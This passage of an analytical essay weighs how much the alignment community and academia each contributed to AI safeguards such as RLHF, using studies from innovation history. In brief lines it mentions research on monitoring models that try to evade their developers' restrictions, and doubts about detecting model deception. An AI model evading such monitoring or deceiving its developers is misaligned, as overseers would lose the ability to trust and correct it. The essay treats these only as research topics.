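| Every borderline entry moved up | 15 of 21 | 71% |
| Overlapping entries merged | 10 of 17 | 59% |
| "Concrete Problems" alone | 4 of 5 | 80% |
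| MIRI's list alone | 3 of 8 | 38% |
| Dietterich's list alone | 4 of 8 | 50% |

The merged count relies on a chart in MIRI's *New paper* (2016), which matches four of MIRI's topics with entries in "Concrete Problems". For example, the chart matches impact measures with side effects and informed oversight with scalable oversight. Each merged pair gets the better of its two scores.

"Concrete Problems" had an advantage because its entries are broad. It suggests ten remedies for reward hacking alone, and the entry counts as a success if any one of them was adopted. If each remedy independently had a 20% chance of adoption, the chance that at least one of the ten would be adopted would be $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or about 89%. Some of the ten have left no obvious trace in current safeguards, including a plan to stop an agent from understanding how its reward is generated.

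Taylor and colleagues deliberately chose less explored topics for MIRI's list, and they were writing about systems much more capable than those of 2016. Some of their ideas may yet prove useful. Dietterich described methods that researchers were already working on, so one would expect more of them to survive. In any case, the gap between the two lists is a single entry, which is far too small to show that academics had better judgement.

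### Naming a problem and supplying the remedy

The problem names in "Concrete Problems" lasted better than many of its proposed solutions. *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (2019) adopted all five problems as its framework, *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) calls the work a landmark, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still uses the cleaning robot. The categories did change, however. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues, including "Concrete Problems" co-authors Schulman and Steinhardt, drew up their own list with four headings, none of which mentioned side effects.

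Credit for scalable oversight is divided. Amodei and colleagues named the problem and proposed a learned reward model as one remedy, a year before Christiano's paper on human preferences. But they cited a 2014 robotics paper by Christian Daniel and colleagues that had already done a version of this with human feedback. Taylor and colleagues cited Knox and Stone's TAMER as an early framework for systems that seek a person's approval. Both alignment lists therefore acknowledged an academic source for the remedy that did best.

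MIRI's question about human imitation outlasted the methods expected to answer it. Taylor and colleagues asked how to train a system to answer questions in ordinary language as a particular person would, given a large collection of that person's earlier answers. This is fairly close to how companies now begin training a chatbot. But the methods that Taylor and colleagues considered most promising came from research on generating images, and nobody produced the guarantee they wanted.

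Mild optimization is a more doubtful success. A system told to make 1,000 paperclips might use every resource it can find to make sure it has made 1,000. Jessica Taylor proposed a "quantilizer", which picks at random from the best 1% of the actions that a trusted source, such as a person, might take. This makes any action at most 100 times more likely, so if the source takes a disastrous action once in a million tries, the quantilizer takes one at most once in 10,000.

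The drift penalty in RLHF has a similar effect to MIRI's proposal, though it penalizes increases in likelihood instead of capping them. The two are close enough to say that the proposal survives in altered form. But OpenAI took the penalty from Natasha Jaques, so MIRI deserves credit for the general idea and perhaps not for the safeguard.

### Impact measures

Researchers did a lot of work on impact measures, and little of it is visible in deployed models. They wanted an agent to avoid damage without a list of everything it might damage. The simplest method subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward:

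$$\text{adjusted reward} = r - \lambda\, d(s, s')$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the task, $s$ is the state of the world that results from the agent's actions, and $s'$ is a state to compare it with. The function $d$ measures the difference between the two states, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

In an invented example, a robot earns 10 points for moving a box and loses one point per step. The short route takes four steps but breaks a vase, and the long route takes six. Without a penalty, the robot takes the short route, which earns 6 points instead of 4. Suppose a penalty subtracts $\lambda$ points for each object the robot changes, including the box. The short route then earns $6 - 2\lambda$, the long route earns $4 - \lambda$, and doing nothing earns 0. The robot spares the vase only if $\lambda$ is above 2, and it moves the box only if $\lambda$ is below 4. Somebody would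 have to find a suitable range of $\lambda$ for every task.

Choosing the comparison state is harder still. Amodei and colleagues warned that if $s'$ is the state of the world at the start, the agent will resist any change, including changes that people make. If $s'$ is what would have happened had the agent done nothing, somebody must define "nothing", and a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may drop it. The measure $d$ is also a problem, because a spinning fan counts as either constant or always changing, depending on how $d$ describes the world.

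Taylor and colleagues found another difficulty: a system told to have little impact might also prevent the benefits its work was meant to bring. If told to build a house, it might build it and then keep the owner out, because living there would change the owner's life.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), which Richard Ngo co-wrote at DeepMind, instead rewarded the agent for leaving possible future tasks achievable. If the agent broke a vase, it would lose the reward for any later task that needed the vase. This also gave the agent a reason to stop people from breaking vases, so the researchers excluded tasks that would have become impossible anyway. They tested the method in gridworlds, simple simulations in which an agent moves between squares. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (January 2021) cited at least six papers on side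 effects, some by university researchers.

The September 2026 system cards for Astra and Opus 5.5 do not appear to describe any penalty for side effects. A chatbot that only writes text cannot break physical objects, so for some years the problem mattered little to the companies. It became relevant again once they let models operate computers, where an agent can delete somebody's files, and Anthropic responded with action screening.

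Developers can now state many limits in ordinary language, because a language model can already identify some of the things people would mind losing. Amodei and colleagues wrote in 2016 that designers really wanted a task done "subject to common-sense constraints on the environment". No system at the time could make the common-sense judgments needed to follow such an instruction, which is probably why researchers tried to replace it with a formula. The entry on side effects would rank higher if action screening counted as a remedy, but screening has no obvious origin in the work on impact measures.

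### Whether scalable oversight ever arrived

A reward model is unreliable where people can't tell good work from bad. In 2018, alignment researchers proposed debate, recursive reward modelling and iterated amplification to address this problem, too late for the 2016 lists to include them.

In Christiano's iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question by dividing it among several copies of a model. Developers train the model to give the combined answer by itself, and the person repeats the process with copies of the improved model. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which the person and the copies also check the model for catastrophic behaviour during training. Critics such as Yudkowsky objected that the method hides the hard part of the problem in how the copies interact.

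Christiano has admitted that debate and similar methods needed models about 100 times larger than he had expected. He had been thinking of Curie, a smaller version of GPT-3. OpenAI did not publish Curie's size, but outsiders estimated it at about 7 billion parameters. A model 100 times larger would have about 700 billion, four times as many as the largest GPT-3. Anyone who evaluated debate in 2021 could easily have called it a failure when the available models were too small.

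In *What just happened?*, Ngo argues that Christiano, Irving and Leike justified RLHF as a first step towards such methods, but that "to a first approximation, this next thing never came." He knows of only two attempts at more principled research on scalable oversight at OpenAI, and says neither went very far.

Some recent research supports him. In April 2025, Joshua Engels and colleagues at MIT used games to study how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. When the stronger model was rated 400 points higher on a scale like the one used to rank chess players, the supervisor succeeded about 52% of the time in a debate game and less than 14% of the time in three others. Two months later, Irving and two colleagues published a new version of debate, but the result was theoretical. No developer seems to have documented using debate to train a deployed model.

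Other recent work counts against him. In November 2025, DeepSeek described DeepSeekMath-V2, an AI model for mathematics. It trained a model to find faults in proofs, added a second check that the faults were real, and used the resulting scores to train a model that writes proofs. This is close to recursive reward modelling, in which AI helps to evaluate AI. Anthropic's automated audit of Opus 5.5 also uses AI to examine a model's behaviour in far more situations than people could check by hand.

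Ngo does not deny that companies use AI in this way, but he thinks Anthropic does so too haphazardly to reliably tell whether its own models are deceiving it. He also thinks the next big obstacle to more capable AI may be grading work that nobody can easily check. He expects scalable oversight to become good enough to produce training data but not to supervise much more capable systems.

His claim is therefore too strong if the "next thing" includes any use of AI to help evaluate AI, but much more defensible if the phrase means a way for people to verify the work of a system more capable than themselves. By the rule above, recursive reward modelling survives in altered form, debate is still a research topic, and iterated amplification appears to have been dropped as a training method.

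DeepSeek's work also makes it harder to assign credit. The company wanted models that were better at mathematics and had no obvious alignment motive. Its method may be evidence that the alignment researchers' idea was influential, or that people trying to build capable models would have come to it anyway.

### Withheld work and steps not taken

Dated lists recover forgotten ideas only if someone published them. Even *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), which tracks work that didn't succeed, has this limit, because it draws only on public information and mostly covers problems on which people can already write papers.

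Some alignment researchers have kept work private because they feared it would speed up AI. Ngo writes that MIRI stopped publishing its research by default for this reason. He also believes that Janus, a pseudonymous researcher, knew about chain-of-thought prompting more than a year before it became popular but did not publicise it widely. Chain-of-thought prompting improves a model's answers by getting it to write out its reasoning first.

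A commenter under Ngo's history, whom others call Jan, wrote that "you get ~zero credit for steps not taken" and gave an example from his own research group, ACS. At a retreat in early 2023, the group discussed how language models might do better with a scratchpad for working things out, and how to build software around them that would let them act as agents. The members wrote none of it up and went back to theory. Jan thinks the group could have become larger and more famous by pursuing these ideas. Instead, it had trouble keeping people and finding money.

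Part of Jan's account can be compared with the public record. Maxwell Nye and colleagues, many of them at Google, published a paper on scratchpads for language models in November 2021, more than a year before the retreat, so the group's silence about scratchpads probably delayed nobody. The group's other ideas may have been newer, but an outsider can't tell without dated notes. Jan was also recalling them after agents had become a large business, and people in that position are especially prone to hindsight bias.

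Jan also pointed out that survivorship bias distorts reputations. Ngo had praised Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and warned the public about its conduct. Jan replied that a more far-sighted Kokotajlo would never have joined OpenAI, and that nobody would then have noticed his integrity. If Jan is right, a history based on well-known people will understate how much restraint there was. But restraint is also easy to claim afterwards, because a researcher who held back a dangerous idea leaves the same published record as one who never had it.

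Scientists have faced this difficulty before. In 1676 Robert Hooke published his law of springs as an anagram, which established his priority without revealing the law. He gave the solution in 1678 and said he had discovered the law eighteen years earlier but kept it back because he wanted to make use of it. The anagram is evidence that he knew the law by 1676, but readers had only his word that he knew it earlier.

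Researchers can now record a prediction without revealing it by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document. They can release the document later so that anyone can check that it matches the hash. But a researcher could publish hashes of a hundred predictions and reveal only the three that came true.

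## Counting papers and tracing inventions backwards

Following old proposals forward includes the ones that failed, but it can miss where a working safeguard came from, because the safeguard may not have come from any listed proposal. People who study innovation have often worked backwards, tracing a finished product to earlier discoveries and counting how many came from each kind of research. Two American government agencies paid for studies of this kind in the 1960s. The studies reached opposite conclusions, and each conclusion suited the agency that had paid for it.

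### Weapons and video recorders

The Department of Defense wanted to know whether its research spending had produced better weapons. In Project Hindsight, teams of specialists examined 20 military systems, including missiles, torpedoes, a howitzer and a night-vision scope. Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson summarised the findings in *Science* in 1967. Isenson, the army colonel who directed the project, then wrote its final report, *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969), for the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering.

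For each system, a team looked for science and technology that the system's predecessor had lacked, then traced these improvements back to key events. An event was a new idea and the work that first showed it was feasible. The teams ignored anything before 1945 and had about three months for each system. They documented 710 events, of which only a few were basic science done with no particular use in mind. In 61% of the events, the researchers had been trying to meet the needs of a specific system.

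The department also compared these results with spending. Between 1945 and 1963 it spent about $10 billion on science and technology, while industry and other federal agencies spent about $6 billion. If useful knowledge had come from each source in proportion to its spending, nearly 40% would have come from outside the department's programmes, but the Hindsight teams put the figure at 5%.

This comparison favours the department because the teams looked only at weapons. The department chose its research with weapons in mind, whereas industry and other agencies presumably spent much of their $6 billion on research with other goals. A similar study of AI that began with Anthropic's content filters and traced only what each version added to the last would credit Anthropic with nearly everything.

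The National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, commissioned a reply from the Illinois Institute of Technology. For *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968), researchers traced five innovations, going back as far as the 1850s: the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, magnetic ferrites (materials used in early computer memory) and a laboratory technique called matrix isolation. Their history of ferrites, for instance, runs from crystal chemistry in 1895 to the first commercial use in the early 1950s. About 70% of the events they recorded were "nonmission" research, done to gain knowledge without special regard for its application.

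| | Project Hindsight | TRACES |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Department of Defense | National Science Foundation |
| Sample | 20 military systems, mostly improvements on earlier ones | Five new civilian innovations |
| Earliest events | 1945 | 1850s |
| Where the tracing ended | Development of the finished system | First introduction of the innovation |
| What counted as a key event | A new idea and the first proof that it was feasible, if the older system had lacked it | A major research or development step towards the innovation |
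| Result | Only a handful of 710 events were undirected basic science | About 70% of events were nonmission research |

### How far back to look

TRACES also recorded when each kind of event happened. Twenty years before an innovation appeared, 70% of the nonmission events behind it had already taken place, but only 38% of the mission-oriented events (research aimed at a particular use) had. A historian who looked back only 20 years would therefore miss most of the nonmission research.

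The table applies several windows to 100 imaginary events, 70 of them nonmission. It counts the other 30 as mission-oriented, although some were later development work.

| Window | Nonmission events included | Mission-oriented events included | Nonmission share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| 30 years | 49 | 23 | 68% |
| 20 years | 21 | 19 | 53% |
| 10 years | 11 | 11 | 48% |

With a shorter time window, basic research falls from a clear majority of the events in TRACES to about half, even though each event is classified as before. But even ten years of TRACES data would not bring the count down to the handful of basic research events in Hindsight, so the window can't be the only reason the two studies disagree.

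Much of the rest probably comes from Hindsight's rule about predecessors. An engineer who designs a torpedo uses Newton's laws, but the rule excludes them because the designer of the previous torpedo used them too. Isenson thought engineers had learned this kind of science as students, and that nobody could have invented the transistor without knowing the physics of electrons in solids. The department acknowledged that its teams had not examined the role of basic science. It also reported that directed basic research took about nine years to reach a weapon, while some undirected research took 20 years or more. A study that looked back only to 1945 would miss much of the slower research.

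For the Hindsight systems, the teams found fewer events the further back they went, which suggests that extending the short window by another 50 years might have added little. However, the teams relied on people who searched "old files and their memories", and both tend to be better for recent work.

Counting events also treats them as equally important. The transistor counted as one event, just as a minor improvement to a fuse would have. The categories were also subject to pressure. The journalist Daniel Greenberg reported that officials at the National Science Foundation and another agency objected to an early draft that called the contribution of recent undirected science "very small". The department rewrote that passage before publication.

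A count of the steps towards RLHF has the same weakness. Eight candidates stand out: Bradley and Terry's formula (1952), TAMER (2008–2009), learning from comparisons (2011–2012), the drift penalty (2017), the use of deep networks (2017), training text systems on a learned model of human ratings (2018–2019), applying the method to general-purpose language models (2019–2020) and InstructGPT (2022). Alignment researchers were responsible for the use of deep networks, the application to general-purpose language models and InstructGPT. That is 60% of the steps since 2017 (three of five), but 38% of those since 1952 (three of eight). The share falls to 30% if the three academic groups that worked on comparisons count as three steps.

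### Heart surgery and newborn babies

In 1966 President Lyndon Johnson said of research that "the time has come to zero in on the targets". Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps, two American medical researchers, doubted that lessons from weapons research applied to medicine, and did their own study. *From Bedside to Bench* (Grant, Green and Mason, 2003) describes the study's method.

Comroe and Dripps asked physicians to name the most important recent advances in treating the heart and lungs, and settled on ten, including open-heart surgery and drugs for high blood pressure. With the help of consultants, they listed 137 bodies of knowledge that these advances had needed. They then looked through about 4,000 articles and chose 529 as key. In 1976 they reported that 62% of the key articles described basic research.

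Comroe and Dripps counted research as basic if the investigator had tried to find the mechanism behind an effect, as well as describing it. A study of patients could therefore count as basic if the doctor was trying to find out why a drug worked. They also sorted the same 529 articles by whether they mentioned any interest in a human disease, and 41% of the articles mentioned none. So the articles support both the claim that most of the key research was basic and the claim that most of it was clinical.

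Comroe and Dripps also chose the articles after they knew which treatments had worked. When they asked outside reviewers to pick the key articles from 42 of their lists, the reviewers chose an average of 8.4 per list, while Comroe and Dripps had chosen 6.7. Nobody seems to have reported how often the two sets of choices matched.

Smith (1987), in *Comroe and Dripps revisited*, called the study unscientific and asked for bigger and better ones. Grant and colleagues tried to repeat it for the intensive care of newborn babies. They surveyed British specialists and began to map the discoveries behind the most popular choices, but soon found they had no rule for where to stop. For example, doctors had known for some time that steroids given before a premature birth help the baby's lungs, but used them widely only after researchers had combined the results of several trials. The statistical method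 for combining trials was therefore essential too, and by the same reasoning, so was whatever that method depended on.

Grant and colleagues gave up on the original design, which they judged "not repeatable, reliable or valid". Instead they collected papers from 1995 to 1999 on five advances, found the works those papers cited, and kept the most cited 5%. They repeated this until they had four generations of papers. Between 2% and 21% of the research was basic, depending on the advance.

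That is far below 62%, but it does not prove Comroe and Dripps wrong. The two studies covered different branches of medicine and classified papers differently, and a chain of citations is a poor guide to what researchers depended on. Grant and colleagues warned readers not to make too much of their figures.

Anyone who traced RLHF in this way would also struggle to decide where to stop. InstructGPT needed graphics chips, the Transformer and large amounts of web text at least as much as it needed human comparisons. A historian who included everything essential would find that neither community had contributed much of it.

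### Leech's estimate of the academic contribution

Nobody seems to have done a study like Hindsight for AI safeguards. The nearest equivalent for AI safety in general is a rough calculation by Gavin Leech, *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Effective altruists often justified work on AI safety by pointing out how few people did it, with estimates of fewer than 100 worldwide. Leech thought these estimates left out academics whose work was useful for safety even if they never used the word. He was a doctoral student at the time and declared this as a conflict of interest.

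Leech compared academia with what he called EA safety, which included work at MIRI, the safety teams of OpenAI and DeepMind, and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. This category roughly matches the alignment community. He guessed that perhaps a third of EA safety work took place at universities, but he counted that work as EA, so the academic total did not include Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley.

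He estimated the share of academic AI work that was relevant to safety with a formula:

$$SR = (C \times CS \times SL) + (S \times SL)$$

$C$ is the share of AI work that aims to make systems more capable, and $S$ is the share on short-term safety, such as making current systems reliable. $CS$ is the fraction of capability work that also helps with short-term safety. $SL$ is the fraction of short-term safety work that also helps with the long-term problem of controlling very advanced AI. The first term covers capability research that happens to be useful, and the second covers deliberate safety work on current systems.

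Leech multiplied the result by the number of academic computer scientists working on AI, which he put at 84,000 to 103,000. He then discounted the total by 80%, so that five academics in adjacent fields counted as much as one person working directly on the long-term problem. He considered this discount very high, and he left several advantages of universities out of the estimate, including experienced supervisors and influence over policy. He concluded that academia probably contributed at least as much as EA safety, to within an order of magnitude.

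All four inputs are guesses. The table shows two invented sets that a reasonable person might choose, with a field of 90,000 academics.

| | Low inputs | High inputs |
|---|---|---|
| $C$, work on capabilities | 90% | 80% |
| $CS$, capability work that helps short-term safety | 1% | 10% |
| $S$, work on short-term safety | 1% | 5% |
| $SL$, short-term safety work that helps in the long term | 5% | 30% |
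| $SR$, relevant share of all academic AI work | 0.095% | 3.9% |
| Relevant academics | 86 | 3,510 |
| The same after the 80% discount | 17 | 702 |

With the low inputs, for instance, the formula gives

$$SR = (0.90 \times 0.01 \times 0.05) + (0.01 \times 0.05) = 0.00095$$

The two answers differ by a factor of 41. If there were 100 dedicated researchers, roughly the number in a well-known review of the field's work in 2019, academia did 15% of the total with the low inputs and 88% with the high ones.

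Leech called most of his numbers rough guesses, invited readers to substitute their own, and later wrote that he thought "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound." But his argument depends on the numbers. With the low inputs, academia contributes about a sixth as much as the dedicated researchers, which gives little support to his title.

### Whether unfocused work helps

Buck Shlegeris replied that EA safety had done about 70% of the work, weighted by value. He gave Leech's view of the relative contributions about a 30% chance of being roughly right. He thought the 70% figure implied a much bigger discount than 80%.

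How much academics' work must be discounted to fit Shlegeris's 70% figure depends on how many academics there were. If 100 dedicated researchers did 70% of the work, everyone else did as much as 43 dedicated researchers would have. The high inputs give 3,510 academics, so each one's work would have to be discounted by about 99% relative to a dedicated researcher's. The low inputs give 86 academics, and the discount would be only 50%. The 70% figure is therefore compatible with either a low or a fairly high opinion of academics' usefulness.

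The main disagreement was about how much researchers with other goals contribute to alignment. Shlegeris thought that alignment probably needs focused attention, and that other research would do little for its core problems. Leech assumed that general skill in AI research transfers fairly well. Another reader, signing as Vojta, said that not knowing about the larger danger might make a researcher's work 10% or 98% less useful. That would leave either 90% or 2% of its value, a 45-fold difference from this one assumption.

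One of Leech's readers described building AI tools for hospital radiology. His team had to train extra models to spot unusual scans and check that each image showed the right part of the body, so they were working on anomaly detection for entirely commercial reasons. Another reader was less impressed by this kind of overlap, saying that nobody would call animal welfare well funded just because many academics study animals.

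Leech gave some examples of useful academic work, and Shlegeris counted nine. Two were theoretical designs. AIXI is an ideal learning agent that no real computer could run, and Schmidhuber's Gödel machine rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is an improvement. The others were inverse reinforcement learning, imitation learning, TAMER, adversarial training, measures of how much control an agent has over its surroundings, Michael Wooldridge's research on game theory, and a 2014 method for learning rewards by asking people.

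Leech thought two pieces of EA work from 2019 alone were more significant than any of these. One proposed building advanced AI as a collection of separate services, and the other analysed how training could produce a model with goals of its own. Shlegeris pointed out that this fitted badly with Leech's high opinion of academic productivity, since the nine examples had taken two decades. Leech answered that the nine were only the ones he happened to know.

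The same examples favour academia as the source of today's safeguards. Imitation learning, TAMER, the 2014 method and adversarial training all have counterparts in current models, whereas neither EA piece is a technique a company could build into a product. But Leech and Shlegeris were asking who had done most to make much more advanced AI controllable. They also wrote before ChatGPT, so its success can't have influenced their opinions. Their estimates are evidence of what two informed people believed in 2020, and it would be a mistake to quote Shlegeris's 70% as the alignment community's share of the credit for RLHF.

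### Newer counts

More recent counts classify actual papers. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research group, trained a model to identify safety research in a very large collection of academic articles. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* counts about 30,000 safety articles between 2017 and 2022, or 2% of all AI research. Prominent topics include data poisoning, gender bias, algorithmic fairness and out-of-distribution detection. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counts about 45,000 for 2018–2023. ETO describes its definition as very broad and warns that the model sometimes includes papers that don't belong.

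A public tracker that appeared in 2026 uses a narrower definition of AI safety. It covers 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine learning conferences. A language model classified each paper by its title and abstract, with separate categories for fairness, explanation and general reliability. That left 2,328 safety papers. Safety papers made up 0.3% of accepted papers in 2019 and 8.3% in 2026, although the 2026 data do not yet include NeurIPS.

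The tracker listed 114 safety papers for 2019 to 2022, while ETO found about 30,000 for a period only two years longer. Most of that gap comes from what each project counted. ETO included articles from any venue if they had an English title or abstract, and it counted research on gender bias as safety research. Neither total is wrong by its own definition, but dividing one by the other to estimate the alignment community's share of safety research would produce a meaningless percentage. The same problem arises on a smaller scale whenever somebody widens "AI safety" to include older work.

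The tracker also recorded which papers had links to a listed safety organisation or funder. Five of the nine safety papers from 2019 did (56%), as did 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose full text was available (16%). The number of papers with such a link therefore grew 30-fold, while the number without one grew from 4 to 804.

The figures are too weak to show that academics overtook the alignment community. There were only nine papers in 2019, so reclassifying one would change that year's result by 11 percentage points. The search for links also missed some, because it covered only listed organisations, the authors' affiliations on the first page and the start of the acknowledgements. The list of organisations doesn't match the alignment community either. It includes Mila, a Montreal institute full of university researchers, which had the second-highest number of papers when each was credited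 to the organisation that seemed to have led it. The 804 other papers may have come from universities, from unlisted companies, or from people whom an alignment organisation had trained.

### Why more papers need not mean more influence

About 95% of the tracker's safety papers date from 2023 or later, so they cannot have contributed to the version of RLHF in the first ChatGPT. Many of them probably exist because of it, since a popular chatbot gave researchers something to attack, examine and improve. The number of safety papers rose from 101 in 2023 to 370 in 2024. The count for those years may be a better measure of how much safeguards influenced research than of the reverse.

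Counting conference papers also leaves out much of the work behind safeguards. Anthropic released Constitutional AI as a preprint, so a count of papers from the three conferences omits it. The count also omits forum posts, where alignment researchers published many of their early arguments, and the labelling instructions and security engineering that make a content filter work. A paper that no developer read counts as much as the InstructGPT paper, just as a small improvement to a missile counted as much as the transistor.

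The topics with the most papers are not necessarily the most important in products. Interpretability accounts for 657 of the 2,328 papers, or 28%. Only 62, or less than 3%, are about monitoring or about controlling models that may be trying to evade their developers' restrictions. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic both monitor their agents. Perhaps a few papers were enough, or perhaps the companies did most of that work themselves and published little of it.

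Money affects the totals as well. Isenson found that universities, companies and military laboratories produced useful events almost exactly in proportion to the applied research funds they received. If AI safety is similar, a count of papers will mostly show who had the funds to hire researchers.

Grant and colleagues' report was published with one by Stephen Hanney and others, who had tried tracing medical research forward from 20 years earlier. Someone could do the same for AI by drawing a random sample of machine learning papers from 2009 and finding out what later researchers did with each one. Unlike the lists of proposals from 2016 and 2017, the sample would include work by people who weren't thinking about safety. It may or may not include TAMER, and most of the other papers would probably have led to nothing.

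## Arguments about what would have happened without one of the communities

Tracing RLHF back to earlier papers can show which ones its developers used, but not what they would have done without them. If Christiano had never read Akrour's work on comparisons, he might have come up with the same method in a week or tried something else. Claims that either community was indispensable depend on guesses like these, some much better than others.

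### What a counterfactual claim has to specify

"Without the alignment community, there would be no RLHF" is too vague to assess because it is unclear what would be missing. If only the 2017 paper were missing, the same researchers could have published much the same thing a year later. If Christiano were missing, Amodei, Leike and Irving would still be there. If the whole community were missing, all four would be gone, and perhaps OpenAI and DeepMind too. According to *What just happened?*, Shane Legg was an early member of LessWrong and gave talks about the risks of advanced AI before he co-founded DeepMind. OpenAI's founders had similar worries. A world without either company would differ from ours in far more ways than how AI models are trained.

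A claim about what would have happened without a person or community must also specify who or what would have taken their place. If Christiano had become an economist, OpenAI could have spent his salary on somebody else. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin studied the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who had died early. The scientists' collaborators published less in those fields afterwards, but outsiders published more, drew on different earlier research, and wrote an unusual number of highly cited papers. Losing an important person can therefore change a field's direction as well as its speed.

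Finally, anyone making such a claim has to specify whether the result would never have come, or would have come later or in a different form. If they mean later, they also have to say what it would be later than. If RLHF and capable language models had both arrived three years late, each generation of models would have had the same protection as in reality. If only RLHF had been late, companies would have spent three years selling models with worse safeguards. A reader of Ngo's history applied the overhang argument to ChatGPT, suggesting that without such a launch, progress might have come later but much faster.

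An argument about what would have happened without a community should treat the benefits and harms of its work the same way. Another of Ngo's readers called it "a kind of accounting fraud" to count the good effects of one's work as counterfactual but not the bad ones.

### Discoveries made more than once

People who think an invention was inevitable often point to cases in which two or more people independently made the same discovery. The sociologist Robert Merton called these cases "multiples". In *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), he described 264 that he and Elinor Barber had examined. Of these, 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three, and 34 had four or more.

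Merton argued that several people normally make the same scientific discovery independently. Many discoveries appear to have only one discoverer because the other people working on them stopped when they read the announcement. He still thought great scientists mattered, because one might make dozens of discoveries that would otherwise have taken dozens of other people.

The Bradley-Terry formula used in RLHF reward models was discovered independently more than once. In 1929, 23 years before Bradley and Terry, the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo published essentially the same formula as a way to rank chess players who had not all played each other. If Bradley and Terry had never worked together, reward models would probably use the same formula under another name.

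But multiples can be common even if many discoveries never happen. In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price imagined a thousand blindfolded people each reaching for one of a thousand apples on a tree. The chance that exactly $k$ people grasp a given apple is approximately

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{-1}}{k!}$$

About 368 apples have no picker, 368 have one and 264 have two or more. Of those 264, about 184 have two pickers, 61 have three and 15 have four, which is close to Merton's 179, 51 and 17. Someone who saw only the picked apples would find that 42% of them had more than one picker, and might conclude that every apple was bound to be picked, even though more than a third are still on the tree.

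Lists of multiples, discoveries that several people made independently, are selective. Historians notice multiples when there has been a quarrel over priority, and nobody lists the discoveries that several people could have made but didn't. The discoveries grouped together as a multiple also often differ. Thomas Kuhn studied one of the most famous examples, the discovery of energy conservation in the 1830s and 1840s, and found that its dozen discoverers had worked on different problems and had not all said the same thing.

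*Idea Twins* (2020), by the management researcher Michaël Bikard, describes a more systematic way to find simultaneous discoveries. When two teams make the same discovery at about the same time, later authors tend to cite both papers together. Bikard searched for papers that others consistently cited side by side and found 578 recent simultaneous discoveries. His method can find cases that never led to a famous quarrel, but it misses those in which the second team gave up or nobody noticed its paper.

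In an earlier study, *Made in Academia* (2018), Bikard compared pairs of papers, one from a university and one from a company, that reported the same discovery. Inventors were 23% less likely to cite the university's paper in their patents. If the same is true of AI, companies might have taken longer to adopt a complete version of RLHF from a university than OpenAI took to adopt its own. Companies' citations may also understate how much academics had already worked out.

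### Whether RLHF was bound to happen

The closest thing to a multiple discovery in the history of RLHF itself dates from September 2019, when groups in Darmstadt and at OpenAI both published work on training a text system with a learned model of human judgements. Yang Gao and two colleagues at Darmstadt had already combined people's preferences with reinforcement learning to produce summaries a year earlier. By Kuhn's standard, though, the two groups did not make the same discovery, because the Darmstadt system could only summarise, while OpenAI was training a general-purpose model.

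A company that relies on selling its current model to fund the next one would look for something like RLHF even if nobody there had ever worried about superhuman AI. One of Ngo's readers argued that AI companies are in this position, because they can't sell a model until it behaves acceptably and need the sales to pay for its successor. Demand for a well-behaved chatbot was also strong. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users within two months of its launch.

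Christiano thinks John Schulman's team built ChatGPT, and that Schulman would have produced RLHF or something equally good without Christiano. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning, and Christiano thinks the success of GPT-3 would have drawn him to language models anyway. Christiano had also talked to many people at OpenAI before he started on RLHF, and says it was never plausible that none of them would think of using reinforcement learning on a language model.

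Habryka, who also accused Christiano's side of changing its argument after ChatGPT, found this example unconvincing because Schulman was himself motivated by safety. Habryka guessed that Schulman would have avoided RLHF if somebody had argued forcefully that it would help commercialise AI. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

Schulman had co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", but *What just happened?* describes him as sympathetic to safety and working mainly on reinforcement learning. Whether he counts as a replacement for the alignment community depends on whom the thought experiment removes. If it removes only people who would never have entered the field without a concern about advanced AI, he probably stays and Christiano's argument works, but if it removes everyone with a safety motive, it removes him too.

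Habryka's better evidence is the delay between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He wrote that a year and a half had passed without any capabilities-focused company outside this circle setting up its own RLHF. The gap was actually two and a half years, which strengthens his argument. OpenAI had published its RLHF work on text in 2019 and 2020, so its competitors could have copied the method but apparently saw no urgent reason to.

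OpenAI's competitors may have been slow to adopt RLHF for reasons unrelated to the method. Google had a capable chatbot in 2021 but was reluctant to release it, and a company with no chatbot on sale has less need to train one to behave well. If so, competitors would have adopted RLHF soon after deciding to sell chatbots. Meta did move quickly once the market was obvious, releasing Llama 2, which it had trained with RLHF on more than a million human comparisons, less than eight months after ChatGPT. But by then OpenAI had shown that the method worked and that people wanted the result, so Meta's speed is poor evidence of how long it would have taken to find the method by itself.

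### People who moved between companies

By the end of 2022, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had all trained chatbots with RLHF. This would be strong evidence that RLHF was inevitable if the three companies had developed it independently.

| Group | What it trained on human judgements | Connection to the 2017 paper | Independent invention? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2019–2022 | GPT-2, then GPT-3 | Christiano and Amodei were co-authors | The original work |
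| Anthropic, 2022 | Its first assistant | Amodei and Tom Brown, both co-authors, helped found the company | No |
| DeepMind, 2022 | Sparrow | Leike, Martic and Legg were co-authors, and Irving came from OpenAI | No |
| Darmstadt, 2019 | A summariser | No shared staff known | Perhaps, for one task |
| Meta, 2023 | Llama 2 | No shared staff needed, since the method was public | No |

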